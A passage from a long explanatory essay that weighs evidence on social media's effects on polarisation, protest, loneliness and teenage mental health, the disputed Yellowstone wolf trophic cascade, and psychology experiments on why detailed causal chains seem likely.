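Most of the experiments address the separate question of whether sorted feeds make people more hostile or extreme. They report effects in standard deviations, a measure of how much people typically differ from the average. Someone in the middle who moves up by 0.1 standard deviations passes about 4% of the population.

For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues paid randomly chosen American users to deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm election. These users spent more time with friends and family and more time watching television alone. They knew less about the news, and their opinions on political issues became less polarised.

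Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, then let academics run much larger experiments during the 2020 presidential election. One team showed users posts in chronological order instead of the order chosen by Meta's algorithm. Nyhan's team cut posts from like-minded sources by about a third, and another team repeated the deactivation experiment. Later researchers studied X, formerly Twitter, without the company's help. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to move hostile political posts up or down the feed. Germain Gauthier and colleagues (2026) paid people to switch X's algorithm on or off.

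| Change | Users | Length | Effect on political attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deactivate Facebook, 2018 | About 1,700 | 4 weeks | Polarisation down by 0.16 standard deviations, but no clear change in dislike of the other party |
| Facebook posts in order of time, 2020 | 23,391 | 3 months | None detected |
| Fewer like-minded posts on Facebook, 2020 | 23,377 | 3 months | None detected |
| Deactivate Facebook, 2020 | 19,857 | 6 weeks | No detectable change in polarisation |
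| X's algorithm on or off, 2023 | 4,965 | 7 weeks | Switching it on made some opinions more conservative, with no clear change in dislike of the other party |
| Hostile posts on X moved up or down, 2024 | 1,256 | 10 days | About 2 points on a 100-point scale of warmth towards the other party |

Nyhan's experiment comes closest to testing Sunstein's argument, and it counts against the argument because people who saw fewer posts from their own side did not become more moderate. Piccardi's result suggests that the tone of posts matters more than whether readers agree with them. The two-point change is small, but Americans' feelings towards the other party had taken about three years to shift that much.

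The experiments on X are also a reason to read the 2020 results cautiously. Gauthier's team found that switching the algorithm on changed opinions but switching it off did not change them back. The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was switched off. Almost everyone in Meta's experiments had used an algorithmic feed for years, so taking it away for three months may have left most of its effect in place. Critics have also pointed out that Meta introduced emergency measures against misinformation around the 2020 election, so the ordinary feed in the experiment may have been less harmful than usual.

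Sunstein's proposed remedy, that websites link to opposing views, has also been tested. In 2018 the sociologist Christopher Bail and colleagues published an experiment in which they paid Americans to spend a month following a Twitter account that reposted messages from the other political side. Republicans became more conservative, and Democrats changed little. Following such an account evidently differs from the chance encounters Sunstein had in mind, since many people who post about politics on Twitter are unusually partisan.

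### What an experiment on individuals misses

All these experiments compare people who live in the same society. Suppose social media has made candidates and television presenters more aggressive, and this has raised everybody's dislike of the other party by ten points, while personally using Facebook adds one more. An experiment that takes Facebook away from some people will measure only the one point, because both groups still hear the same candidates and watch the same television.

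Researchers have to compare whole groups or countries to find such an effect, so they lose the benefit of choosing people at random. Levi Boxell, working with Gentzkow and Shapiro, found that polarisation in the United States between 1996 and 2016 grew most among the oldest Americans, who used the internet least. The three later compared twelve rich countries over four decades. Dislike of other parties rose fastest in the United States but fell in six countries, including Germany and Sweden, where the internet also spread to almost everyone.

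These comparisons make it unlikely that the internet polarises every society. They do not rule out that it has polarised Americans, because an 80-year-old who has never used Twitter may watch a news channel whose presenters use it all day. The effect may also depend on the place. When Nejla Asimovic and colleagues paid people in Bosnia and Herzegovina to leave Facebook, they came to think less well of other ethnic groups, especially if they lived in areas with little ethnic mixing. Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson's condition would explain this, since people in a segregated town may find more variety on the internet than among their neighbours.

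The second half of Sunstein's prediction, that sorting would drive groups apart, is therefore still disputed. The part that experiments can measure is small.

### Cheap organising and democracy

Between about 2008 and 2011, many writers expected social media to help people overthrow or restrain bad governments. Clay Shirky made the best-known case in his 2008 book *Here Comes Everybody*. He argued that bringing strangers together used to require an organisation with staff, money and leaders, which gave governments something to watch and people to arrest. Once anyone could reach thousands of people for free, crowds could form without an organisation. In a 2011 article, Shirky added that governments could not easily block these tools, because doing so would also annoy citizens who used them for ordinary purposes. He expected the benefits to take years or decades. Others expected faster results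 during that year's Arab uprisings. The Egyptian activist Wael Ghonim said that anyone who wanted to liberate a society should just give it the internet.

The first step was right, in that social media did help bring people out to protest. Ruben Enikolopov, Alexey Makarin and Maria Petrova studied the Russian protests of December 2011 against electoral fraud. A city with more protesters might have had more social media users simply because its people were younger or more political. To account for this, they used the fact that the Russian network VK began among students at one university in St Petersburg and spread faster in cities that happened to have sent students there at the same time as its founder. A 10% increase in a city's VK users raised the number of protesters by about 19%. Chinese censors seem to have reached the same conclusion about social media. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and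 Margaret Roberts reported in 2013 that the censors left much harsh criticism of officials online but removed posts that might bring crowds together.

The second step, from more protest to more democracy, mostly did not happen. The political scientist Erica Chenoweth found that about 65% of non-violent campaigns to remove a government succeeded in the 1990s, but only about 34% did in the 2010s. Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights, found that freedom declined in more countries than it improved in every year from 2006 to 2024. Tunisia, the only country to stay democratic for long after the Arab uprisings, lost much of its democracy after its president suspended parliament in 2021. None of this shows that social media made matters worse, and the decline in Freedom House's ratings began before most people used social media.

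The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci offers one explanation for the failures. Movements once spent months building an organisation before they could fill a square, and that work gave them leaders who could negotiate and change tactics. A movement that fills the square in a week has not developed such leaders.

Social media also makes it easier for people who do not support democracy to organise. Two studies cited in *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) found that the spread of VK in Russia and of Twitter in the United States increased hate crimes. Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson had noticed the possibility in the 1990s, when they listed militia members alongside particle physicists and *Star Trek* fans as scattered people who could now find one another.

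The widest test covers about 840,000 people in 116 countries between 2008 and 2017. Sergei Guriev, Nikita Melnikov and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya found that as mobile internet reached a region, its people became less confident in their government and more aware of corruption, but only where the internet was uncensored. In Europe, governing parties lost votes and populist parties gained them. Shirky had hoped that voters would learn about corruption and punish it in this way. On the whole, the writers of 2008 to 2011 were right that organising would get easier and wrong that democracy would benefit most. Evgeny Morozov was more accurate when he warned in 2011 that authoritarian governments would use the same networks for surveillance and propaganda.

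### Loneliness and the first families online

*Internet paradox* (Kraut, Patterson and colleagues, 1998) followed 169 people in 73 Pittsburgh households during their first one or two years online. Those who used the internet more became lonelier and less socially involved, and reported more symptoms of depression. The changes were small but surprising, because people used the internet mainly to communicate, which usually makes people feel better. One possible reason was that chatting with distant acquaintances took time from family and close friends. If so, loneliness would spread as more homes got connected.

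Kiesler, Kraut and colleagues (2001) returned to the families and reported in *Internet Evolution and Social Impact* that most of the harm had gone by early 1998. Loneliness no longer rose with internet use, and symptoms of depression now fell with it. Only the link with stress remained. In 1995 few of these people's friends and relatives had been online, so using the internet meant talking to other people instead. A few years later they could write to their own friends. The effect of going online depended on who else was online, which no study of the first users could have revealed.

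The team also tried to run a randomized experiment. They recruited people who had just bought a computer or a television, and offered free internet access to a random half of the computer buyers' households. Within six months, 84% of the households without the offer had bought access themselves, and 94% of those with the offer had access, so the two groups differed too little for a useful comparison. When a technology spreads this fast, few people soon remain without it to serve as a control group.

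Kiesler and colleagues therefore had to compare heavier and lighter users among the 446 people in the sample. Heavier users reported more friends, more time with them in person and slightly more trust in others. Extraverts who used the internet more became less lonely, while introverts who used it more became lonelier. Heavier users also came to know slightly less about Pittsburgh and were less keen to stay there, which is weak evidence of the withdrawal from local life that Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson had described. The prediction of general loneliness did not come true for the internet of the 1990s.

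### Facebook's arrival at colleges

Later worries about mental health concern social media and the young. The most informative study relies on Facebook's gradual rollout, which began at Harvard in February 2004 and reached other colleges in batches over the next two and a half years. Braghieri and colleagues matched the opening dates at 775 colleges with more than 430,000 responses to a national survey of students' health. They tested whether mental health worsened at colleges that had just received Facebook, compared with colleges whose access had not changed over the same period. This comparison rules out explanations based on permanent differences between colleges or on anything that affected all students at once, such as a recession.

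After Facebook arrived, students' mental health worsened by 0.085 standard deviations. Braghieri and colleagues estimate that this is about a fifth of the effect of losing a job, or equivalent to depression rising from 25 to 27 students in every hundred. The effect was larger for students living off campus and for those outside fraternities and sororities, who might feel that everyone else was having a better time. Students also came to believe that their classmates drank more. Both results fit the idea that students felt worse because they compared themselves with what others posted.

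Unlike the deactivation experiments, this design includes any effect on students who never signed up. It compares whole communities with and without Facebook, since about 85% of students at colleges with access had joined by September 2005. *thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023), a post on a statistics blog, sets the design apart from the field's many graphs that mark a technology's arrival with a vertical line and leave readers to infer its effect.

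The study by Braghieri and colleagues still leaves a lot uncertain. The survey they used did not ask students whether they used Facebook. They assume that, without Facebook, mental health would have followed the same path at colleges that got it early and those that got it late, but the early colleges were more selective and their students had worse mental health to begin with. Facebook was also a very different product in 2005, with no news feed, and students read it on a computer. The researchers estimate that Facebook could account for about 24% of the later rise in severe depression among students, but they call the assumptions behind that figure relatively strong.

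### The dispute over teenagers

The number of Americans aged 18 to 23 who reported a major depressive episode in the past year rose by 83% between 2008 and 2018, and teenagers' mental health worsened too. In *The Anxious Generation* (2024), the psychologist Jonathan Haidt blames smartphones and social media. He argues that the timing fits, that girls who use social media heavily are much more likely to be depressed, and that the harm is collective, since a girl who gives up Instagram on her own loses touch with her friends.

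Critics such as the psychologist Candice Odgers reply that most studies find weak links and cannot tell whether social media makes teenagers depressed or depressed teenagers spend more time on it. In 2019 Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that digital technology explained at most 0.4% of the differences in their well-being. Haidt and his colleagues answered that this average hid a stronger link because it combined social media with television and girls with boys. Matti Vuorre and Przybylski compared the spread of Facebook with the well-being of nearly a million people in 72 countries and found no sign of harm at the national level.

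Experiments on adults find small benefits from leaving social media. In a 2018 experiment, deactivating accounts raised well-being by about 0.09 standard deviations. In a larger 2020 experiment, deactivating Facebook improved people's emotional state by 0.06 standard deviations and deactivating Instagram improved it by 0.04, with women under 25 gaining most from leaving Instagram. These experiments cannot settle the argument about teenagers, because no participants were under 18 and participants' friends stayed online.

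Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues estimated, in dollars, the difference between quitting TikTok alone and quitting together. They asked American college students how much they would need to be paid to give it up for four weeks while everyone else kept it, and the average answer was about $59. But the students were willing to pay about $28 on average to have everyone at their college, themselves included, give it up. If those answers are sincere, many students use TikTok mainly because others do, and an experiment that removes one person at a time will understate what they would gain from leaving together.

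Both sides can find support in the newest studies. *Planned Social Media Ban and Depression and Anxiety in Adolescents* (Bilston, Brown and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 365 Australians aged 10 to 15. Those who had started using social media younger were more anxious, but starting age accounted for only about 5% of the differences in anxiety, and anxious children may start earlier. *Adolescent Mental Health in the Age of Social Media* (Lim, Cheng and Lim, 2026) reviews the evidence and concludes that the risk depends more on how vulnerable a teenager is and what they see than on hours of screen time. It is reasonable to believe that social media harms some teenagers, but it has not been proven that it caused most of the rise in depression.

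### Australia's age limit

In December 2025 Australia began requiring large platforms to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from having accounts. This looked like the right way to test Haidt's argument, because it applied to everyone's friends at once. He predicted that children would get back "countless hours of their childhoods" to sleep, study or socialise (quoted in Geraghty and Goldstein, 2026, *New Australian Law Restricts Social Media for Kids. Is It Working?*).

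The eSafety Commissioner's official evaluation, *Early days, early insights* (2026), surveyed more than 4,000 children and their parents before the law took effect and about 1,000 of the same families three months later. The share of children aged 10 to 15 with an account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4% to 42.1%. Most children reported little or no change in their offline activities or well-being.

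That result is very little evidence on whether social media harms children, because most of those who used it kept using it. Only about one child in ten lost an account. If losing one improved a child's mental health by as much as Facebook's arrival had worsened students', the average over all children would rise by less than 0.01 standard deviations, far too little for a survey of 1,000 to detect. The survey also has no comparison group of Australian children of the same age whom the law did not cover, so it cannot separate the law's effects from those of a new school year.

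Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) reports on a smaller study that did include older teenagers. The study followed 408 people aged 12 to 17, and more than 85% of those under 16 were still using restricted platforms after three months. Daily use fell slightly among those aged 14 and 15 and rose among those over 16. Children had roughly forecast this continued use. In the weeks before the law took effect, 75% of the social media users in Bilston's sample said they intended to continue, with or without an account.

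The law has already had other effects. The share of parents who did not know that their child had recently used social media rose from 23.3% to 33.3%. *Australia's Age Ban, Three Months In*, from Stanford's Tech Impact and Policy Center, adds that the share of children using messaging services at least daily rose from 40.5% to 52.3%, so some of the time taken from social media went to messaging. Other results are more encouraging for Haidt. Fewer children now agreed that most people their age used social media (74.0%, down from 85.1%), and fewer felt that those without it were missing out. If the harm is collective, these beliefs should change before well-being does. The evaluation will continue for two years, and stricter enforcement could still make it a real test.

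### Who foresaw the effects that now seem important

Three years before Facebook existed, Sunstein foresaw that the internet would make rapid cascades of false information more likely. He described how South Africa's president Thabo Mbeki had come across websites denying that HIV causes AIDS and had then spread doubt about the link.

Sunstein was less accurate about who would do the filtering. Like Negroponte, he imagined readers choosing their own topics from a menu, and most of his remedies were meant for websites run by editors. Companies now rank posts in the main feeds by what keeps people reading, whether or not they asked for it. One of his examples, a television recorder that learned its owner's tastes and suggested programmes, was close to this, but he treated it as another way for viewers to get what they wanted.

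Michael Goldhaber, a former physicist, came closer to predicting the business that resulted. He argued in 1997 that information was becoming so plentiful that people would compete for attention instead, and that some would do almost anything to get it. Journalists returned to his essays about twenty years later because he seemed to have been right, so his case has the same selection bias as Wells's.

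Sunstein, Shirky, and Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson did not predict the effect that now worries parents most, which is that young people might feel worse because they are watching their own friends. Kraut and his colleagues didn't predict it either. They measured depression and included teenagers, but they were looking for people who talked to strangers instead of their families.

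## Wolves in Yellowstone: a chain of effects put to the test

Ecologists can sometimes test a chain of effects in nature by fencing off a patch of ground and comparing it with the patch next to it. Nobody can do the same for cars by rebuilding an American city without them to see whether its suburbs would have grown anyway. The most famous chain that ecologists have tested with fences starts with the wolves of Yellowstone National Park, in the western United States. It involves no technology, but it has the same form as cascade stories about cars or the internet, and researchers have checked its links much more closely.

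### The story and its links

Government hunters had killed off Yellowstone's wolves by the 1920s. In 1995 and 1996, biologists released 31 wolves from Canada into the park. According to the popular account, this set off a trophic cascade, in which a change in predators affects the animals they eat and then the plants those animals eat. Sustainable Human's *How Wolves Change Rivers* (2014), a video narrated by the British writer George Monbiot, made the story famous. The journalist Johnathan Hettinger reports that it has been viewed 45 million times on YouTube.

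In the story, wolves kill some of the elk and frighten the rest away from the streams. Willows and aspens grow tall again on the banks. Beavers return because they eat willow and build dams with it, and their ponds attract fish, frogs and birds. Roots and dams steady the banks, so the rivers change course. National Geographic also credits the wolves with cleaner drinking water for the 106,000 residents of Billings, Montana.

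Each link needs its own evidence:

| Link | Evidence it would need |
|---|---|
| Wolves reduce the number of elk | Elk counts, with separate figures for deaths from hunters, bears, cougars and hard winters |
| Wolves keep elk away from streams | Tracking of individual elk in dangerous and safe places |
| Less browsing by elk lets willows recover | Repeated measurements of the same willows, with fenced plots for comparison |
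| Taller willows bring back beavers | Beaver surveys that also show where the animals came from |
| Willows and beavers change the rivers | Surveys of stream channels over decades, with and without beavers |

The reintroduction alone provides little of this. Boyce (2018), in *Wolves for Yellowstone*, calls it an experiment that lacked replication, randomization and controls. DeLoss (2024) notes in *Apex predators not a quick fix for restoring ecosystems* that cougars and grizzly bears also recovered at about the same time.

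The fall in elk is well documented. Counts of the northern herd dropped from about 19,000 in 1994 to about 4,000 in 2013. The government's 1994 environmental impact statement forecast that wolves would reduce elk by 5–30%, which was the right direction but seems to have been too small. It is hard to say how much too small, because wolves weren't the only cause. Bears and cougars kill elk too, and hunters outside the park shot more than a thousand in some winters. Daniel MacNulty, an ecologist at Utah State University, says in Live Science's *Did reintroducing Wolves to Yellowstone really cause an ecological cascade?* that ignoring the other predators is a major problem with the simple story.

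The evidence that wolves frightened elk away from streams is weaker. Michel Kohl, MacNulty and colleagues reported in 2018 that elk with tracking collars kept using the most dangerous places, but at times of day when wolves were less active. An elk that visits a stream at noon instead of at dawn can still eat the willows.

### Fences and dams

In 2001 Tom Hobbs and David Cooper of Colorado State University began an experiment on small streams in northern Yellowstone. They fenced some plots to keep out browsing animals and built small dams to raise the groundwater, as beavers would. At each of four sites they compared willows with a fence, a dam, both or neither. They and their colleagues published two decades of results in 2024.

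If wolves had reduced browsing enough for willows to recover, willows in the untreated plots should have grown as much as the others, but they grew far less. *Understanding controls on state-transition of riparian willow ecosystems on Yellowstone's northern range*, the summary of a 2017 talk on the experiment, reports that the untreated willows grew by 60 cm in 17 years. Willows with both a fence and a dam grew by more than 500 cm, and those with only one of the two grew by an amount in between. Only the combination produced the height that Hobbs's team expected of a restored willow stand. The team also measured willows at 21 randomly chosen sites where it had changed nothing. Those willows had also stayed short, so the four experimental sites were probably not unusually poor.

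Bison are part of the reason. Andriuzzi, in *NREL authors recognized for research on apex predators*, explains that elk declined but bison became abundant, so browsing stayed heavy. Wolves rarely kill adult bison. *Bite‐DNA Shows Substantial Browsing on Willows (Salix spp.) by North American Bison* (2026) adds genetic evidence that bison eat a lot of willow. A forecast of the willows' recovery based only on elk numbers would have missed this browsing by bison.

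The other reason is a lack of water. After the wolves disappeared, elk ate the willows down, and beavers lost their food and building material. Their abandoned dams gave way, the streams cut deeper into their beds, and the groundwater sank below the reach of many willow roots. Wolf, Cooper and Hobbs, in *Hydrologic regime and herbivory stabilize an alternative state in Yellowstone National Park*, found that streams may now have cut deeper than at any time in the past two thousand years. Willows need the high water table that beaver dams provide, but beavers need tall willows to build dams, and bringing back wolves supplies neither the water nor the tall willows.

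Undoing the cause of a change therefore may not reverse the change. Even if the loss of wolves ruined the willows, returning the wolves may not repair them, because other things changed in the meantime. Ecologists call this hysteresis. Switching off X's algorithm likewise failed to undo its effect on users' opinions. According to a research summary from UC Santa Cruz (2025), it is better to prevent the loss of large predators than to try to restore them.

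The last two links in the story have less support. *Hot off the press*, a post about the experiment on the research team's website, reports that beavers have not returned in significant numbers. Beavers did increase elsewhere in the park, but some of them probably descend from the 129 that biologists released in the national forest just to the north between 1986 and 1999. William Ripple and Robert Beschta of Oregon State University have argued that large predators can change streams through their effect on plants, which is more plausible for the banks of a creek than for the course of a river.

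Every plot in the experiment was in a park with wolves, so the results show what was holding willows back but not how much of the 60 cm was due to the wolves.

### A rise of 1,500%

Soon afterwards, *The strength of the Yellowstone trophic cascade after wolf reintroduction* (Ripple, Beschta and colleagues, 2025) reported a very different result from the same measurements. It used the willow heights that Hobbs's team had recorded at 25 unfenced sites, which were four control plots and the 21 additional sites. Average height rose from 92 cm in 2001 to 192 cm in 2020. Ripple and his colleagues argued that height understates growth because willows also get wider, so they converted each height into crown volume, the space that the stems and leaves fill. Average volume rose from 0.3 to 4.8 cubic metres, or about 1,500%. They ranked this increase above 82% of the effects in a worldwide review of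 trophic cascades, and a later correction raised that figure to 98%.

Their formula, which came from other researchers' measurements of about fifty willows, amounts to:

crown volume in cubic metres = 0.31 × (height in metres)^3.25

"Twice as tall" and "1,500% bigger" describe the same willows. Doubling a willow's height multiplies its estimated volume by 9.5, and averaging widens the gap between the two figures because tall plants contribute so much of the volume. For example, two willows of 1 m and 3 m have the same average height as two of 2 m, but nearly twice the average volume.

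MacNulty, Cooper and colleagues (2025) made this their main objection in *Flawed analysis invalidates claim of a strong Yellowstone trophic cascade*. Nobody had measured the volume of the willows at the 25 sites, so the larger figure was not new evidence. They also called the formula circular, because the researchers who devised it had calculated each plant's volume from its height and two widths, then used height to predict volume.

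The critics are right about the 1,500%, but the charge of circularity goes too far. If a willow's width were unrelated to its height, the formula would have a power of about 1. A power of 3.25 means that the taller willows in the sample were also much wider, which is a real finding about those plants. Ripple offered a similar defence in *Yellowstone’s Wolves And The Controversy Racking Ecologists Right Now* (Spalding, 2025), saying that field measurements support the formula.

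It is less clear that the formula fits the willows in the study. Its developers warned against using it on moderately or heavily browsed plants, whose crowns are often lopsided or full of gaps. At the 25 sites, animals had usually bitten more than a quarter of the shoots. Also, 38% of the willows used to develop the formula belonged to a species absent from the Hobbs data.

The comparison over time may be the weakest part. Only 22 of the 25 sites had measurements in 2020, and only three of those also had measurements from 2001. Nobody knows how large the willows at the other 19 were at the start, so part of the change in the averages may reflect differences between sites rather than growth. This could make growth look larger or smaller than it was, and it affects both the doubling in height and the rise in volume. Ripple's team told Spalding that one could say the same of every other analysis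 of Yellowstone's cascades, but if that is true, it is a reason to doubt those analyses too.

MacNulty and his co-authors also criticised the choice of photographs, two of which showed almost the same spot, and the failure to account for hunting. They objected to the worldwide ranking because the review covered plant communities that had stabilised, while Yellowstone's are still changing. Ripple has since acknowledged that cougars and hunting may have contributed.

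One comparison in the Ripple paper can support either side. At one site in 2020, willows averaged 195 cm tall inside a fence and 165 cm outside it. Ripple and his colleagues took the small gap as a sign that browsing no longer held the willows back much. But Hobbs's team would also expect a small gap where dry ground is the main obstacle to growth.

Ripple said in late 2025 that his team had prepared a detailed reply. Oregon State University's *Publications* includes a 2026 reply in a related dispute about aspen, but none about willows. His defence so far is mainly his comments to journalists, which are too brief to answer the objection about unmatched sites. His opponents are not neutral either, since Cooper helped run the original experiment. Jake Goheen, an ecologist at Iowa State University who worked on neither paper, told Live Science that the evidence did not establish a strong effect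 of wolves on willows, though he did not rule one out.

### The same argument about aspen

In July 2025 Luke Painter, Beschta and Ripple reported that the density of young aspen trees had risen 152-fold between 1998 and 2021. MacNulty, Brice and colleagues replied in *Overstating trophic cascade strength following large carnivore restoration in Yellowstone* that Painter's team had miscalculated the starting density and that the true rise was 17.5-fold. Even that average depended on a small minority of plots, and most showed little or no change.

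Painter's team published a correction to its paper and a reply titled *An ecologically significant trophic cascade in Yellowstone*. A 17.5-fold increase could be significant for the birds that nest in those few plots, but it is poor evidence of recovery across the whole area.

Researchers had earlier disagreed about which trees to measure. MacNulty et al. (2024) argued that measuring the five tallest young aspens in a stand can show whether any are growing up, but exaggerates how well the whole stand is doing.

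MacNulty and Ripple's team disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. MacNulty accepts that a trophic cascade has occurred, and Ripple's team accepts that the ecosystem has not simply returned to its earlier state. They disagree about how strong the cascade is and how much of it wolves caused.

### The cats of Borneo

Another popular chain begins in Borneo in the 1950s, when the World Health Organization sprayed houses with the insecticide DDT to control malaria. In the usual version, insects absorbed the poison, lizards ate the insects, and cats ate the lizards and died. Rats then multiplied and threatened the villages with plague, so the Royal Air Force parachuted in 14,000 cats.

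Parts of this story happened. Health workers sprayed houses, and people reported that cats died afterwards. Many versions also include caterpillars damaging thatched roofs after spraying, which a 1963 article in the organization's bulletin described. In March 1960 the air force dropped cats by parachute to Bario, in the highlands of Sarawak, where rats were threatening crops.

Newspapers at the time mentioned 23 cats, and the figure of 14,000 appeared only in later retellings. Nobody seems to have shown that the cats were poisoned through lizards; they could have swallowed the poison by licking their fur. There is also little evidence for the threat of plague. The documented events were odd, but people who retold the story linked them into one neat sequence, which tends to be convincing.

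### From a true chain to a useful forecast

Some cascades are real and strong. James Estes has studied sea otters in the North Pacific for decades (UC Santa Cruz, 2011). Otters eat sea urchins, and urchins eat kelp. Estes and his colleagues found that after killer whales began eating otters around the Aleutian Islands in the 1990s, the weight of urchins rose about eightfold and the density of kelp fell by a factor of about twelve. The chain is short, and no other animal replaced the otters in keeping urchins in check.

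Fear of predators can also start a cascade. In *Fear of large carnivores causes a trophic cascade*, Suraci, Clinchy and colleagues (2016) played recordings of large predators to wild raccoons for a month. The raccoons spent less time feeding, and their prey benefited. This was a true experiment, but it involved smaller animals and fewer links than the Yellowstone story. According to *Do Wolves Protect Forests?*, a 2025 study from Wisconsin, the evidence that large carnivores set off such cascades is relatively weak.

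Every link in a chain of effects can be real and the final effect can still be small. Suppose wolves caused half of a fall in elk, elk did half of the browsing, and browsing explained half of the willows' poor growth. Wolves would then account for only an eighth of the possible recovery. Ogburn thought an invention's indirect effects usually weakened at each step, and partial causes like these are one reason they might. MacNulty told Live Science that to find the size of the Yellowstone effect, researchers would need to measure how much willow has increased since the wolves returned, and then work out how much of the increase is due to wolves alone.

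The size of the effect matters in Colorado, where voters narrowly approved a wolf reintroduction in 2020. Campaigners had used the popular story about Yellowstone as a forecast, promising Colorado the same ecological benefits, according to MacNulty in Discover Wildlife's *They felt they’d been deceived*. *Rapid riparian ecosystem decline in Rocky Mountain National Park* (2025) describes the damage wolves would have to repair in one part of the state. Tall willows and open water there declined by more than 90% between 1999 and 2019, probably in large part because of browsing by elk and moose, and the damage may be hard to reverse without direct human action. A more useful forecast for Colorado would estimate separately how many elk and moose the wolves would kill, how much browsing would remain, and whether the ground was still wet enough for willows.

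## Experiments on why detailed chains of events seem likely

Many people believed the popular story about Yellowstone without seeing evidence for most of its steps. Psychology experiments help explain why such stories persuade people. Many of these experiments start from a simple rule of probability.

### The conjunction rule

Two events together cannot be more probable than either one alone:

P(A and B) ≤ P(B)

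Evans suggested that electric cars will close petrol stations and that fewer people will then smoke. Every future in which both happen is also one in which fewer people smoke, but smoking could also fall while petrol stations stay open. Adding a detail to a story therefore lowers its probability or, at best, leaves it the same. People who rate the longer story as more probable commit the conjunction fallacy.

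In a 1983 article, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman described a test of 115 professional forecasters at a congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were analysts at companies, universities or research institutes, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability that both this suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland would happen that year. Poland's government had imposed martial law seven months before the congress, so an invasion was easy to picture.

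The table gives the average estimates for this pair of questions and two others. The averages are geometric means, which stop a few large answers from dominating.

| Who answered | Outcome alone | Outcome with a cause |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasters | US and Soviet Union suspend relations: 0.14% | Russia invades Poland and they suspend relations: 0.47% |
| Forecasters | US oil consumption falls by 30%: 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically and consumption falls by 30%: 0.36% |
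| 245 students | A North American flood drowns over 1,000 people: 2.2% | A Californian earthquake causes a flood that drowns over 1,000 people: 3.1% |

Adding the invasion more than tripled the estimate. Tversky and Kahneman thought the effect was smaller for oil because anyone who imagines a large fall in consumption already thinks of high prices.

The forecasters can be partly defended. Each of them saw only one version of the question, so nobody contradicted himself. The version that mentioned Poland also reminded its readers of a plausible way for relations to break down. If the other group had simply not thought of Poland, then 0.14% was too low, 0.47% may have been reasonable, and the mistake was a failure of imagination rather than logic. The two powers did not suspend relations in 1983, but one outcome cannot show which of two such small estimates was better. Even if this defence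 is right, a government that had asked for the forecast would have had a problem, because the answer depended heavily on whether the question mentioned one possible cause.

The defence does not cover experiments in which the same person judged both possibilities. In October 1980, 93 people ranked possible results for the tennis champion Björn Borg if he reached the next Wimbledon final, and 72% thought him more likely to lose the first set but win the match than to lose the first set. In another experiment, students chose a sequence of colours and won $25 if it appeared during 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. One choice was red, green, red, red, red. Another was the same sequence with an extra green at the start, so it could never appear without the shorter one. Of the 125 students who played for real money, 65% chose the longer sequence, which had a more typical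 share of greens.

A detail is more persuasive when it supplies a cause. Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 students whether a man chosen at random from a health survey was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had one and be over 55. The second answer is wrong, but 58% chose it. They then changed the question so that one man had the heart attack and a different man was over 55. Age no longer explained the heart attack, and the error rate fell to 29%.

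Adding a motive had much the same effect. Students read about a smuggler under police investigation and ranked the conclusions the police might reach by likelihood. Only 23% thought it more likely that he had killed an employee than that he was a drug addict. The figure rose to 50% when the first option said he had killed the employee to stop him talking to the police, even though this excluded every other motive.

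Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it easier to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely both are to happen. Suppose a forecaster thinks that an invasion of Poland has a 2% chance of happening and, if it happened, a 10% chance of leading to a break in relations. The probability of both is 0.2%, but the forecaster may start from the 10% and not adjust down far enough. A story about a chain of events encourages this error at every link, because readers have to accept each event to follow the next.

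These experiments do not show how often people make the mistake in ordinary life, because Tversky and Kahneman wrote the questions to provoke it. They acknowledged that their error rates were not an unbiased estimate of how common it is.

### Imagining and explaining an event

Just imagining an event can also make it seem more likely. Shortly before the 1976 American presidential election, Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked 97 students to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning thought a Carter victory more likely than did those who imagined Ford winning. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a successful college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would be invited to a major end-of-season game, but they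 did not predict a better win-loss record. In both experiments, asking students to explain the imagined event as well made no further difference.

In 1982 Larry Gregory, Robert Cialdini and Kathleen Carpenter reported that people who imagined winning a contest or being arrested came to think that event more likely to happen to them. In another of their experiments, some householders in Arizona heard about the benefits of cable television, while others imagined themselves enjoying those benefits. About 47% of those who imagined the benefits later subscribed, compared with about 20% of those who only heard about them. A vivid forecast of how people will use a technology may therefore help to bring that use about, which would make the forecaster look more perceptive than he was.

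Derek Koehler reviewed experiments in which people explained or imagined a possibility in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991), and concluded that doing so made them more confident that it was true. In his account, people temporarily assume the possibility is true and check how well the evidence fits, but rarely check whether the evidence would fit another possibility equally well. For example, someone who explains how the telephone will empty the cities will notice the firms that could move out, but may never ask what else a telephone would let a firm do.

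More recent work has mostly supported this conclusion. Tešić and Hahn describe the effect of explanations on confidence as a consistent finding, and add that people find simple explanations easier to believe. A cascade story can be both detailed and simple, because it traces many particulars to one cause.

No direct repeat of Carroll's election experiment seems to exist, and his football result was mixed from the start. Imagining an event also doesn't always make it seem more likely. In 1985 Steven Sherman, Cialdini and two colleagues asked students to imagine catching an invented disease. Students thought they were more likely to catch it when the symptoms were familiar, such as headaches and aching muscles. When the symptoms were hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver, they thought they were less likely to catch it than students who had not imagined it. In *Thinking About Low-Probability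 Events*, mock jurors likewise gave more weight to the possibility of a coincidental DNA match when they could easily imagine other people who would match.

Steven Sloman and colleagues found in 2004 that listing examples can also make a category seem less probable. This happened when the examples were unusual, such as rare causes of death, even though the category still included everything else. So people more readily imagine effects that resemble familiar ones. This may make a forecaster too confident that video calls will replace meetings, and too dismissive of a consequence with no obvious precedent.

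### Tetlock's scenario exercises

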